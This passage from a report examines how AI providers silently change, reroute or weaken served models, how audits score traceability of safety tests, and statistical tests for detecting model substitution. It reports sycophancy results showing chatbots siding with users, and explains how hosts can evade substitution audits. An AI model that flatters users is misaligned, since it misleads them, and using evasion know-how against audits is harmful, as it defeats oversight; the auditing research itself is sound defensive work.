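By 10 June Anthropic had told Goldman it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber and biology requests already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

The company gave its reasons in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with "very few false positives". This is mainly an argument about the launch schedule. (Providers have other security reasons for secrecy, which are a separate matter.)

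The claim about false positives probably has some merit, because the spokesperson warned that users might see more of them under the visible system. But only Anthropic could count the false positives of a hidden safeguard. A developer who wrongly received a weakened answer had no reason to report it as anything but an ordinary mistake, so Anthropic lacked the user reports that usually help correct false positives.

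Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to create competing AI systems, and that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. It updated the system card on 11 June and acknowledged in the changelog that an earlier version had described a different safeguard, but didn't reproduce the old description there. Someone who reads only the current card can learn from its section on model welfare that the earlier safeguard modified Claude's capabilities at runtime, but not which methods it used.

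Anthropic announced that the visible fallback would start "this week" but gave no exact time, so a researcher may be unable to tell which safeguard applied to outputs she collected in those few days.

#### Later changes to Fable 5

Since then, Anthropic has routinely made its fallbacks visible. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app displays a notice and labels the response with the model that answered. The notice is useful because the classifiers also check files, search results and the app's memory, so a switch may have nothing to do with what the user typed. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, has a similar classifier for frontier AI development. It visibly hands those requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

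Even visible safeguards can change while a model's name stays the same. On 6 August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic still restricted dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The update reached its own apps and API first, and the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow, so for a time the same biology question could get an answer from Fable 5 on one platform and from an Opus model on another. Anthropic also changed the model that answers blocked biology requests, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by autumn.

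Anthropic announced all of this, but a biology benchmark run on "Fable 5" in July still measured something quite different from the same benchmark run in September. A researcher would need to know the date, platform and classifier version for each run to interpret the two scores.

### A retired model and a hidden ancestor

*DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a post on the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, describes a substitution that DeepSeek announced in its changelog. From noon Beijing time on 14 September 2026, DeepSeek would answer every request for deepseek-v4-pro with V4.1 Flash, a smaller and faster model, until it released V4.1 Pro. It gave no date for that release.

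DeepSeek charged Flash's lower prices for these requests, about a third of V4 Pro's price for output and under a quarter for input. It said that in its own tests Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro. It also announced the change about four days ahead in its changelog, in a banner and by email, so it was not passing off a cheap model as an expensive one.

It still caused trouble for customers who had tested their products on V4 Pro. One developer of educational software said that each new model follows his safety instructions slightly differently, so a switch means another safety review, and four days is a short time to do one. Requests to a retired model more often return an error, which is inconvenient but hard to miss. DeepSeek instead kept programs working, so an engineer who had overlooked the email might have noticed only a smaller bill. DeepSeek has repeatedly moved its older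 alias deepseek-chat to new models, but a name like deepseek-v4-pro appears to identify one specific model.

The email also went only to DeepSeek's own customers. If the insurer buys access to DeepSeek's model through a software vendor, it depends on the vendor to pass on the news. The insurer would rely less on forwarded emails if each response named both the requested model and the model that answered, and the vendor's software kept both names.

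In March 2026, the maker of the coding tool Cursor released a model under a new name, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A user found Kimi's name in a model identifier in the tool's traffic. Cursor then confirmed the origin, and one of its founders conceded that the announcement should have mentioned it.

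Composer 2 was more than a relabeled Kimi K2.5, because Cursor had trained the model considerably further. The name "Composer 2" correctly identified the model that answered but didn't show which base model it was built on. That could matter to a customer whose rules restrict models from certain countries, or to a researcher who wants to know whether two products are independent. A snapshot identifier wouldn't normally show the base model either, so a record would need a separate entry for it.

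### Sorting the cases

In the table below, "undisclosed" means that the provider deliberately did something and didn't tell the people affected at the time. This is broader than a silent update, which requires that the provider not disclose the change publicly at all. Fable 5's hidden safeguard wasn't a silent update, because Anthropic had described it in a public document.

| Class | Case | What the provider told people | Record that would have shown it |
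|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | Launch post, and a notice each time | Answering model |
| Announced | Fable 5's biology classifier loosened (August 2026) | Public announcement | Classifier version and platform |
| Announced | DeepSeek answers V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | Changelog, banner and email, about four days ahead | Requested and answering models |
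| Undisclosed | ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages (September 2025) | Plan published beforehand; no notice of the start or of each switch | Answering model for each message |
| Undisclosed, later visible | GPT-5.3-Codex requests go to GPT-5.2 (early 2026) | Warning about the monitors; notices of rerouting came later | Answering model and reason |
| Undisclosed | Cursor builds Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 (March 2026) | Nothing about the base model until a user found it | Base model |
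| Undisclosed, later replaced | Fable 5 weakens answers on frontier AI development (June 2026) | A passage in the system card; no notice to affected users | Interventions applied to the response |
| Accidental | GPT-5's router fails (August 2025) | Explanation the next day | Variant and thinking mode |
| Accidental | Three faults degrade Claude (August–September 2025) | Detailed report in September | Server group, chip and software build |

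Naming the model that answered would have exposed most of the deliberate switches, but not the Claude faults or Fable 5's hidden safeguard. In those cases the named model did answer, but something around it had changed.

These nine cases show that some of the largest AI companies make such changes, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar changes went unnoticed. We know about these cases because users complained, someone inspected an app's traffic, or the company described what it had done. All three are more likely when the change is large and the product is popular. Smaller changes are easier to miss. For example, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users in its release notes that it will keep adjusting the settings for how long its models think, but few of those adjustments are likely to become news.

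The list also makes companies that disclose more look worse. Anthropic appears most often, partly because it published a detailed account of its faults and described its hidden safeguard in writing. Ready learned of the safeguard from that description. Without it, a weakening that affected 0.03% of traffic might have gone undetected for months. A small host with no published incidents may be more reliable than Anthropic, or may have fewer users and disclose less.

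The percentages also can't be combined into an overall rate. The 16% is a share of one model's requests in its worst hour, the 5% is an upper limit on sessions, and the 0.03% is a forecast of traffic. Estimating how often a model's name misleads its users would require choosing a sample of services before knowing whether anything was wrong with them, then testing them all.

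## Can a published safety test be traced to the system that answers users?

Several studies have chosen a set of companies in advance and examined what each discloses. Most of them test whether an outsider can trace an answer back to the safety tests of the system that produced it, which is a narrower question than how often a model's name misleads. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between an answer and those tests a chain of custody, a term courts use for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.

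Published security findings about ordinary software can often be traced to the software they cover. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a security warning lists the affected versions of a program, and that an audit of a device's built-in software can cite a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. A different file has a different hash, so anyone with a copy can check whether it is the audited one. Customers of a hosted model can't do this because they never receive the file.

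Ristea and Mavroudis define the missing property formally. Let $i$ be an identifier, such as a model name, and let $C$ be the circumstances in which people want to rely on a test, such as a range of dates, regions and customers. Write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that the identifier leads to in circumstance $c$, including the weights, prompts, classifiers and serving software. The identifier is stable over $C$ if there is a single configuration $s$ such that

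$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

A safety claim is "bound" if its identifier leads to a configuration and is stable wherever people use the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound". An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell from the identifier whether it applies to the system they are using.

In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded changes. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. A regulator would need to know both to check the fix.

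### What nine developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall published the most detailed of these audits in August 2026. They scored nine developers that run their own APIs on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement of old models, safety tests and reproducibility. They also scored seven hosts on four different questions. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the passage each score was based on. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't rescore the companies.

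| What the developer does publicly | Developers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| Keeps a central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated by its API identifier | 1 of 9 |
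| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match a response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot runs | 0 of 7 |

Most of these developers test their models and publish the results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred pages long. But readers usually can't find out which API version the results apply to.

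Anthropic comes closest, stating in that card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. Abraham and Bucknall call this a partial pass because, for some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some with their safeguards removed. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate how dangerous a model could be, but that score may come from a snapshot that no customer can use.

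The score of zero for matching a response to an evaluation depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. Under the scoring guide, an outsider must be able to connect a model in the API to a specific published evaluation, and Opus 4.7 arguably meets that standard. Abraham and Bucknall also want a way to check that the tested system is the one answering, which no developer offers. A developer could meet the scoring guide's standard with a sentence in its system card, but this additional check requires some kind of technical proof.

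The zeros are still the audit's most reliable results, because a single counterexample would overturn any of them, and Abraham and Bucknall searched current and archived documents for one. The total scores, which ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, deserve less weight. A company can earn up to three points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but would earn one for completely linking a response to an evaluation. Meta's API was also in preview or behind a waiting list for part of the study, so there was less to inspect.

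A score of zero means only that Abraham and Bucknall found nothing public, and they say explicitly that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. OpenAI presumably knows which snapshots it tested, and it may have an internal log of every later change. Whether that log exists hardly matters to the insurer when it chooses a model, since it can't see the log either way. It matters a great deal to a regulator, because a rule can require the company to hand over an existing log, but a company without one would first have to build a system to keep it.

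### GPT-5 under two sets of names

Suppose the insurer's compliance officer wants to know how GPT-5 performed in safety tests before the company builds an assistant on it. OpenAI's system card for the model reports how often several variants avoided unsafe output in each test category. The main variants are called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that matches these snapshots to the tested variants.

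The officer could reasonably guess that this snapshot belongs to the release the card describes, because the date in its name is GPT-5's launch date. But the release included several systems with different scores, and she can't rule out a change to the weights between the last test and the launch.

A reader of a published safety test would also struggle to find out which content rules applied. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and don't mention model versions, so OpenAI can change what its models are supposed to refuse without mentioning GPT-5. The reader might not be able to run her own tests either, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking. OpenAI could fix much of this by printing an API identifier above each column of scores and giving the date of the policy it tested against.

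### Ten releases behind one alias

Even a well-labelled safety test can go out of date if it names an alias, because the provider can point the alias at a new model. The alias deepseek-chat went through ten releases in the nineteen months from May 2024, so a safety test of "deepseek-chat" described the current model for about two months on average. In one of those releases, V2.5, DeepSeek merged its general and coding models and pointed both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder at the new model. It kept both names so that customers' programs would continue to work.

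DeepSeek documented these releases, so a researcher who recorded the date of her test can look up which release she used. She needs both the date and the provider's release history to do this. Google warns customers that its auto-updated alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, and the hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for older Llama models to newer ones. Customers who read these policies know that the model will change, but they still need a dated record to find out when it did.

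A model can also remain available on one platform after it is retired from another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September. For those 143 days, an auditor who wanted to repeat an old test of the model had to use Bedrock, where the software around the weights may have been different.

### Precision labels and content hashes

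Two hosts publish information that most of the industry leaves out. One of them, Together AI, lists the numerical format in which it serves each model, from 16-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent disclosure at the other six hosts. Those hosts may have commercial reasons for not publishing the format, but Together AI's practice suggests that doing so is technically feasible.

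Replicate identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps older versions available through its API. A researcher can publish the hash with her results so that others can later request the same version. The hash identifies the files Replicate is supposed to run, but a customer who receives only an answer can't compute the hash from it, so she has to trust that Replicate ran those files. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go a little too far when they conclude that an evaluator could verify that the later version is identical, bit for bit, to the one she tested. The hash does solve the problem of moving aliases, because new files would have a new hash.

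The hosts' total scores hide these differences. Six of the seven scored three out of four, including Together AI and Replicate, which earned their points for different things.

### A second audit and a broader index

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). It looked for the exact version that a company evaluated, an API identifier for the version it serves, and an explanation of which changes lead to new tests or narrow the old safety claims. No provider supplied all three.

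The two audits cover similar ground and use the same central terms, "silent updates" and "chain of custody". They may also share people or data, so it is safer to treat them as one finding than as independent confirmation.

The ICML study also included four small experiments on deployed systems. One examined responses that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing, which an evaluator who counts only refusals could miss. Another compared different endpoints for DeepSeek V3. A third compared languages within one deployment, and the last repeated prompts under deterministic settings for 30 days. Behaviour could vary in all these respects, but the experiments couldn't show what caused the variation. A model may well respond differently in Polish and English without a hidden update or any other change to its components. That difference would still be a reason not to rely on an English safety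 test for Polish-speaking customers.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on transparency more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall is due to changes in the index, which raised the bar for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But Wan and colleagues also found cases of a company no longer disclosing something it used to publish.

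Abraham and Bucknall cite the Index as evidence that disclosure after deployment is especially weak. However, Wan and colleagues single out disclosure about how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. A company could publish excellent usage statistics without revealing which snapshot answers its users. The rankings also differ. In the Index, Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more, whereas OpenAI ranked ahead of Anthropic on post-deployment changes. A high overall transparency score therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone can trace a safety test to the system that answers users.

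### Do API scores carry over to chatbots?

Poor documentation matters more if a model behaves differently on a chatbot website than through the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested for such differences in seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to each chatbot's website and to the closest matching model in the API, within seconds of each other. They used new accounts with memory, personalisation and web search switched off, except that on Gemini they could only ask the model not to search the web.

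The seven systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the website, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven did worse through the website, and their answers there were also less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The pattern didn't hold on every benchmark. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, but GPT-5.3 Instant won by about three points in ChatGPT, so someone using API scores to choose the less biased model for chatbot users would have picked the wrong one.

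The average gap between API and chatbot scores was largest on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The test presents a personal dispute twice, with the moral roles reversed, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Averaged over the seven systems, the pass rate was 79% through the API and 67% through the chatbots. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 73% through the API and 44% through the chatbot. This is the most worrying result in the study because sycophancy matters mostly in conversations with the public, where it was more common than the API scores suggested.

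Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chatbots. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots' but barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing the sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the reasoning effort did so in only one of eight comparisons. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so hidden instructions could still explain part of the gap.

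Routing was another possible explanation, since a provider might send some accounts to a different model. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting 200 questions about social bias to each of three accounts per provider, three times. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. For each Claude and Gemini system, the accounts scored within about a point of each other. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is evidence against large differences between accounts on this test. But the accounts were all new, with the same subscription and network, so the test wouldn't have detected a router that treated long-standing customers differently. It also wouldn't have detected one that chose a model for each message in the same way for everyone.

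The comparison also depends on matching each chatbot to its API model, which was partly guesswork because providers don't generally reveal which snapshot a chatbot runs. Some of the gap could therefore come from different weights, but even then the API score would be a poor description of the chatbot.

### Same version string, different behaviour

A precise version string doesn't guarantee the same behaviour across two API routes. *The name is not the model*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with 100 harmful requests. The experimenter sent each one to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through OpenRouter and directly to Google at the same time. A panel of eleven AI models graded the responses, and by its median rating Gemini complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. On both routes, Gemini usually refused the most serious requests, such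 as those about explosives. Nearly all the differences between the routes were on requests about things like fraud, piracy and hacking.

The experimenter then sent requests through two fixed OpenRouter routes that both reported the version gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219. The model complied with 25 requests on one route that it refused on the other, and no requests showed the reverse pattern. Over twelve days, compliance through OpenRouter under that version string fell from 57% to 19%. A hidden change at Google could explain the fall, but so could OpenRouter sending more of the later requests through the stricter route.

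The test covered one model behind one gateway, with a system prompt instructing it to be as helpful as possible, and the names of the two routes are OpenRouter's own labels. The result can't establish how common such gaps are, a limit stated in the post, but it does show that two people can test the "same" dated version in the same month and reach very different conclusions about its safety.

Researchers can at least make such changes easier to spot. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that the conference require a small set of repeatable checks with any paper whose main claims rely on a hosted model. Readers could later rerun the checks to see whether the service still behaves as it did during the original experiment.

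OpenAI has offered a more detailed identifier than a version string, a code called system_fingerprint that it says identifies the backend configuration that served a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, using one account, one prompt and fixed settings. Even the most stable name, the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses.

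This could have happened without OpenAI changing the weights 37 times. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and two servers with slightly different software might have different codes but give equivalent answers. Ristea and Mavroudis count an identifier as unstable only when the configurations behind it differ materially, and we can't tell from the codes whether these did. The codes can help to show which snapshot an alias points to. Of the 129 codes that appeared under gpt-4o-2024-08-06, 121 also appeared under the plain name gpt-4o, while the other two gpt-4o snapshots shared no codes with the plain name. That fits OpenAI's documentation of the alias. But OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it.

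## How well can outsiders identify a model from its answers?

Version strings and backend codes come from the provider, so they are only as trustworthy as the provider. The model's answers are harder to fake. Models differ in their wording, the facts they get right and the options they tend to choose, and an outsider can test for these differences without the provider's help.

Such tests work well when a host answers every request with an entirely different model. They are much less reliable when the host runs the right model at lower precision or substitutes a cheaper model for only a few requests. Customers are also least likely to notice these changes on their own.

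### Why not ask the model?

Asking a model what it is isn't a reliable way to identify it, because a model has no special access to its own name and gives whatever answer its training and instructions make likely. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only one of the models tested gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered "DeepMind". Such mistakes usually arise because developers train models on text written by other companies' models.

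Even a correct answer is rarely specific enough. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to four open-weight models, 500 times each. The models named a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. The name is also easy to change. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually gave that name. The insurer could do the same innocently by giving its assistant a friendly name.

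### Classifying answers to chosen prompts

A model's wrong answers about its identity can still help identify it, because different models give different wrong answers. Pasquini and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers differ between models but stay consistent for any one model when its system prompt or sampling settings change. They began with about 50 candidates, including questions about the model's maker, requests it should refuse and sentences that mix languages. They then searched these for a small set that worked well together and chose eight.

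An auditor sends the eight prompts to an application. Software converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network uses these lists to pick the most likely of 42 known model versions. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on simulated applications with many different prompts and settings, and it picked the right version more than 95% of the time. The auditor needs labelled answers from every candidate model, but not the models' weights.

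This classifier always picks one of its 42 models, even if the real model isn't among them. Another design turns the answers into a signature and finds the closest match in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the network. In both designs, small changes to a model should not change the result. That suits finding out roughly which model runs behind a chatbot, but it doesn't help a customer who suspects that a host has compressed the weights.

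### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor often knows which model the host should be running and only needs to check whether the answers match that model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, repeating each prompt several times because the answers vary at random. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 Wikipedia excerpts for the model to continue. Each side gave about ten answers per prompt, with at most 50 tokens per answer.

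For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token. Let $P$ be the distribution of the trusted copy's answers and $Q$ the distribution of the host's. The test estimates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,z\sim Q}[k(y,z)]$$

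The terms cancel and the discrepancy is zero when the host's answers resemble the trusted answers as closely as the answers within each set resemble one another. Two models that tend to answer differently produce more matches within a set than between sets, which makes the discrepancy positive.

Chance alone produces some discrepancy. To find out how much, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the discrepancy each time. The test flags the host if the real discrepancy is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, so a host with identical behaviour has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

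A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). The test had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In a harder version, which compared characters rather than tokens, the test always detected a swap to a different model, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

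### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A host could notice that someone keeps sending it the same 25 fragments of Wikipedia. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending ordinary prompts once each. Their test, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has four steps:

1. Send the host 100 prompts from real conversations and collect one answer to each.
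2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt on a local copy of the model.
3. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens come. (The score is the average logarithm of each token's position in the list.)
4. For each prompt, find the fraction of local answers that score lower than the host's answer, breaking ties at random.

If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to rank at the bottom, in the middle or at the top, so the 100 fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. With $n$ prompts, and with $r_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th smallest fraction, it is

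$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)}-\frac{i-\tfrac{1}{2}}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

A large value suggests that the host's answers are too surprising, or not surprising enough, for the model it claims to run.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of their rank-based test over substitution rates from none to all of the requests. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the average ranged from 0.39 for Gemma to 0.64 for Llama. Also given 100 answers from the host, Gao and colleagues' test scored lower on all three. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank-based test averaged about 0.05, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it couldn't detect them. It also requires a local copy of the weights, which rules out closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude.

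### Tracking log-probabilities

An auditor learns little about a model from each text answer. If a small change to the weights lowered the probability of "yes" from 60% to 59%, the auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to detect it. A few readings of the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token) would be enough, provided they aren't too noisy.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. In their experiments, they repeated this ten times for each version they compared. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two sets of readings, and the sets contain $m$ different tokens, the statistic is

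$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|.$$

Shuffling the readings again shows how large $S$ gets by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They measured how well each test separated altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor scored 0.915 and Gao and colleagues' equality test scored 0.670. The monitor could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but had difficulty detecting a fine-tuning method that changes the weights less. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with the monitor and $146 with the equality test.

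This method needs no trusted copy of the model, because it compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones. For the same reason, it can't show that the host was running the right model when monitoring began. It also can't distinguish new weights from new chips or a new software library. The insurer can still use an alarm to decide when to rerun its own tests.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so one-token requests no longer worked there.

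### Watching which tools a model picks

Many models now call tools, which are outside functions such as a calendar or an email service, and some systems return only the call and no text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's choice of tool as a fingerprint. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three that create calendar entries, and makes a neutral request like "schedule a meeting". Models have stable preferences among equivalent tools, probably because of their training.

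The test uses 20 such situations and repeats each one 50 times, with the tools in random order. It records how often the model picks each tool, makes no call or produces a malformed one. The test statistic is the squared distance between the host's frequencies and the trusted model's, and the threshold again comes from shuffling. The trusted model can be a local copy or, for a closed model, the developer's API.

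Different models are relatively easy to tell apart. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself, but Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test also distinguished all 630 pairs.

A host that adds a hidden prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" to each request doesn't change the model's weights, but it may change the model's wording, and a test that compares wording can then wrongly indicate that the model was substituted. Wang and colleagues tested five models with three different system messages each, the shortest of which was a single space. The weights never changed in these 15 trials, but the equality test raised 10 false alarms, the rank-based test raised 8, an adapted version of LLMmap raised 3 and AgentProv raised 1. With so few trials, AgentProv's actual false-alarm rate under hidden prompts could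 be as high as about 30%, but its advantage over the equality test is large.

These flags are false if the auditor claims that the host swapped the model. But the host did change the service without telling anyone, and a customer may want to know about that too. Some differences are trivial. Zhu and colleagues found one host whose software dropped the space at the start of each answer. The equality test flagged this host in every trial, but in only 21% of trials after they restored the space.

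### Cai and colleagues' case against software-only tests

In 2025, Cai and colleagues tried to defeat the tests then available, starting with quantization. They trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish a model's answers from those of its own 8-bit version, with 10,000 training examples from each. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7% across four model families, about what guessing would achieve. Benchmarks were little better at detecting the change. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits, a gap that an auditor could easily attribute to chance or to an undisclosed temperature setting.

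They then simulated a host that mixes genuine and substituted answers. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the equality test's power fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, although both groups used short continuations of Wikipedia text. That median also covers watermarks and 4-bit weights, which may explain part of the difference.

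Log-probabilities gave a stronger but noisy signal. The same weights produced slightly different values on different chips and with different serving software, sometimes from the first few tokens. Cai and colleagues also tried removing randomness by always taking the most probable token, but over 100 prompts, the output of commercial services never exactly matched that of their local copy. An auditor therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a host can hide small changes within that tolerance. The host can also stop returning log-probabilities.

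They concluded that "no universally applicable and robust software-based method" could reliably catch a determined provider, and recommended trusted hardware instead. A test that a determined provider can evade can still catch a careless reseller or an honest mistake.

### How many requests does it take?

Mixed traffic is hard to detect for a simple reason: the auditor has to be lucky enough to receive a substituted answer. Suppose a host sends a random fraction $\rho$ of requests to a cheaper model, and every probe (a test request) perfectly identifies the model that answered it. The chance of catching at least one substitution in $n$ probes is

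$$1-(1-\rho)^n.$$

If the host substitutes another model on 10% of requests, 29 probes give a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. At 1%, the same chance takes 299 probes, which still cost little to send.

Real probes sometimes flag genuine answers by mistake. If each probe does so 3% of the time, an honest host has a 59% chance of at least one flag in 29 probes and is almost certain to get one in 299. A single flag proves very little, so the auditor has to count the flags and check whether there are too many for an honest host.

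To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5% with 29 probes, the auditor has to require at least four flags. This lowers the chance of catching the host that substitutes 10% of requests from 95% to 51%. Getting back to 95% takes 80 probes and a threshold of six flags. For the host that substitutes 1%, the auditor has to distinguish a flag rate of 3.97% from one of 3%, which takes about 3,900 probes.

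A 3% error rate is realistic. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 16 commercial models contradicted their own earlier answers to test questions and found rates of 1.3% to 16.2%.

A test that wrongly flags only 5% of honest hosts can still produce many false accusations when an auditor tests a whole market. If 10 of 100 hosts cheat, such a test with 95% power would flag nine or ten of the cheats and four or five honest hosts, so about a third of the flagged hosts would be innocent. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a host, but not to publish its name.

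The arithmetic also assumes that the host chooses at random which requests to send to a substitute model. If it substitutes only at busy times, or only for long-standing customers, 299 probes sent from one new account at a quiet time may all reach the genuine model.

### Do later tests change the verdict?

Fang and colleagues' test, KBF, uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. These lie between facts that nearly every model gets right, such as the height of Everest, and facts that no model reliably gets right, such as the height of an obscure hill. For some facts in this range, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The tester collects such facts from the official API, keeps those with stable numerical answers, and sends the same questions to the reseller. The tester then counts the disagreements and compares the total with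 a cautious upper estimate of how often the official model gives inconsistent answers.

KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Fang and colleagues then tested five models with different role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. KBF again made no mistakes across 30 genuine cases and 60 substitutions. On the same 30 genuine cases, the equality test raised 29 false alarms and LLMmap raised 19. Fang and colleagues invented KBF and adapted the rival tests to the task themselves, but their results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that changes to the setup around a model can easily disrupt older tests.

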